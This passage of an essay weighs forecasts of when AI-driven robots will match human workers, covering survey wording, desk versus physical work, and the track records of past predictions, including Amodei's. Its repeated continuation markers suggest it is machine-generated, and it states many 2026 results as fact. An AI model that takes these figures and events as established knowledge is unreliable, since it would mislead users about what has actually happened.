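The question about tasks was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the question about occupations was when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply. The dates given in 2023 were 69 years apart. This is strange, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do the same for every occupation.

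AI Impacts told both groups to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. The need for economic deployment therefore cannot explain the later date for full automation, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation as needing deployment as well as capability.

A likelier cause is how the project asked the questions. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different people answered each one, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already found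 the gap in 2016, putting full automation of labour 122 years away. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but if wording can move the answer by 69 years, these surveys can't settle whether robots will match people in 2040 or in 2080.

A date such as 2047 is also easy to misread. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and 2047 is the year the combined curve crosses 50 percent. If half the researchers thought something was 90 percent likely by 2047 and the other half thought it was 10 percent likely, the average would be 50 percent, although nobody thought the odds were even. In the 2023 survey, the combined curve for tasks reached 10 percent in 2027.

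The surveys' standard is harder to meet than Amodei's in two ways, because machines must outperform human workers, not just most humans, and must also cost less. The standard is easier in one way, because AI Impacts told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The two harder conditions probably matter more for physical work, so a researcher who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply by 2047 should expect Amodei's prediction to come true somewhat earlier.

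### Desk work and physical work

Most forecasts made in 2026 give much earlier dates than the surveys do, but many of them are about work done on a computer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models based on trends in computing power, in the 2030s. These estimates are for artificial general intelligence, which many people define without requiring a body.

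In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary office work. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. Success means work of just acceptable quality, so the study forecasts when AI will be competent at these tasks rather than when it will be better than people.

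Patel expects much more. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of mathematics, where AI had gone in about two years from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, because researchers can try many ideas and measure which ones work. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI.

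Amodei's argument is weaker for robot hardware, because a computer can't fully check whether a new design works. If AI overtakes the experts in every field by 2030, it will know more about plumbing than any plumber, but it may still lack the robot hardware to do the work.

Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at better than even, and Erdil puts it at about 20 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could speed up AI research enormously without more chips or more real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks they probably could, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be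 confident that they could.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If that includes physical work, as it seems to, it is probably the closest of these forecasts to a date for Amodei's prediction. Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He therefore allows about 13 years between simple physical jobs and full automation. That gap seems reasonable, since lifting a frail patient leaves much less room for error than folding a shirt.

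Roboticists disagree about the timing, even within one university. Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley, co-founded the company that made π0.5, the VLA that did well after 50 demonstrations. In September 2025 he said on Patel's podcast that his median estimate for robots that could run a household on their own was 2030. A month earlier, his Berkeley colleague Goldberg had said capable humanoids would not arrive within ten years. Brooks expects no dexterous hands on general sale before 2030. When he first made that forecast, in 2018, he hoped they would arrive by 2040.

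Levine and Goldberg aren't predicting quite the same thing, since a robot on wheels could run a household. Each also has a stake in the answer. Levine's company needs investors to believe that general-purpose robots are close, while Goldberg's sells machines for narrow jobs. All three men made these forecasts before GPT-6 Astra came out, and its results might change their minds. Goldberg would have the most reason to reconsider, because Astra picked up some skill without the robot data he considers essential. Brooks would have less, because none of the autumn's real robots had the kind of hand he is waiting for.

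### Two track records

The study of Claude-controlled robots by Bhamidipaty and colleagues includes a chart of forecasts of general-purpose robots. Such forecasts have been failing since at least 1983. One of the better-argued ones came from Moravec, after whom the paradox is named. In *Scientific American* in December 1999, he extrapolated from the growth of computing power and predicted that by 2010 robots the size of people would do simple chores such as dusting and taking out the rubbish. Computers did become far more powerful, but the robots didn't arrive, because computing power was only one of the things they lacked.

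Self-driving cars have a slightly better record. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led the Google project that became Waymo, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence when he reached driving age in about four and a half years. The son is now in his early twenties and would still need one in most American towns. But Waymo now runs a large driverless taxi service, so the forecast was badly wrong about the date but much less wrong about whether a machine could do the job.

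Recent forecasts of AI have mostly erred in the other direction. Todd compared 18 months of them with what happened:

- Todd himself was more bullish than most, and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September.
- Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. It did so in April.
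- Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Aggressive forecasts could still be too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, a change that the scenario puts 12 months away would take 16 months. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. So forecasters underestimated what AI could do but were about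 right on how slowly the economy would change, and a prediction about robots involves both AI capabilities and economic change.

Todd's record of AI forecasts covers only 18 months, while the record for robots covers more than four decades. Over a longer period, AI forecasts look much more like robot forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His prediction was close to Amodei's but set a deadline, and it failed. AI forecasts were too optimistic for decades before they became too cautious, so the failure of past robot forecasts doesn't prove that today's robot forecasts will fail too.

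Researchers surveyed in 2016 underestimated how long AI would take to fold laundry and overestimated how long it would take to excel at mathematics. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop worker in about six years. They expected AI to take more than thirty years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. AI had reached that standard by the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of a century early. Robots do not yet fold laundry at human speed, though they are predicted to do so next year.

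Each record is partly relevant to a forecast about robots built with AI's help. General AI models increasingly handle programming robots, recognising objects and planning what to do, and their progress over the past year resembles Todd's record. Between July and November, these models went from failing at nearly every robot-arm task to tying a knot. Progress on better fingers, touch sensors, durable joints and proof of safety around people fits the older record, because it still depends on physical construction and trials. AI may yet change this by designing better hardware, but so far it has done little to improve robot hands.

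The mix also depends on how much the forecast covers. A forecast of the first useful household robot can rely fairly heavily on the AI record, because the robot's makers can choose chores that suit clumsy grippers. Amodei's prediction covers basically everything, including chores that need good hands, so the date will probably depend on the parts of the technology that improve slowest.

### Predicting the future "for free"

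At the end of the podcast, Kamath asked Amodei what he knew that the audience didn't. Amodei said he didn't know many such things, because most of his view of the world came from public information. In his experience, people dismiss a conclusion because it seems too weird or too big a change, even when a simple curve points to it. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says it is "almost like you can predict the future for free". He added that this takes some observation and intuition, and that reasoning from pure logic is another kind of mistake.

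His best example comes from his work on GPT-2 at OpenAI in 2019, when he saw that models improved steadily with more data, computing power and capacity. He expected this to continue, though many people inside and outside the company did not, and he was right. In August 2023 he made a more specific forecast that also held up, telling Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation.

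His dated predictions since then have tended to be too early. In March 2025 he said AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months, and might write essentially all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 90 percent forecast as missed. This is fair for the world's code as a whole, although at the leading AI companies the forecast came roughly true within about a year of its deadline. The same site counts only one success among five settled forecasts, which seems to contradict Todd's result, but it records the most publicized predictions, which are often the most extreme.

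Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. By June 2026, Amodei was writing of another year or two, so the date had slipped by about a year. It is too early to judge his May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, or the hopes in *Machines of Loving Grace*. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026) estimates that the world has gone about 18 percent of the way towards 18 of those hopes, none of which is about robots. Many of them were for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so a low score in 2026 doesn't mean they have failed.

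In a January 2025 interview with *The Wall Street Journal* in Davos, Amodei came closest to giving a date for what he told Kamath. He thought AI might be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2027 or not long afterwards. He then said it would eventually be better than all humans at everything, even robotics. As he did with Kamath, he placed robots in a later stage, and he gave a date only for the earlier one.

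In September 2026, Amodei told CBS News that AI's exponential growth was a reason to slow down, and that he hadn't appreciated how fast the technology would progress. This seems odd, since his forecasts often came true later than he predicted. He may have underestimated what the models would be able to do and overestimated how quickly people would adopt them.

The difficulty in forecasting robots' progress is choosing which trend to extend. At the rate Anthropic estimates for the past, robots would take until about 2060 to become able to do half of the physical work that is now beyond them. If Robocurve's trend continued, the best score on its six tests with real robot arms would be close to full marks around the end of 2026. Playground's two forecasts for the hardest tasks differ more than threefold, depending on how much past data they extend. Anyone extending these simple curves first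 has to decide whether the past year marked a lasting change. Even a correct curve can mislead if it measures only part of the problem, as Moravec's forecast shows.

Amodei didn't offer Kamath a curve for robots. He argued from first principles, without observations, that "building robots is a skill", which is close to the mistake he warned against half an hour later. The autumn results provide some of the missing observations, but he couldn't have known them in February.

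Todd suggests assuming that whatever AI company leaders expect in six months will take between six and 18. Amodei told Patel his hunch was that capable robotics would arrive two to five years after February 2026. Allowing for up to three times the wait gives a range of two to fifteen years, or 2028 to 2041. Because this applies a rule for short software forecasts to many years of hardware work, the later half of the range deserves more weight. And he predicted only that robotics would be "revolutionized", which could happen years before robots were better than most people at bathing a child.
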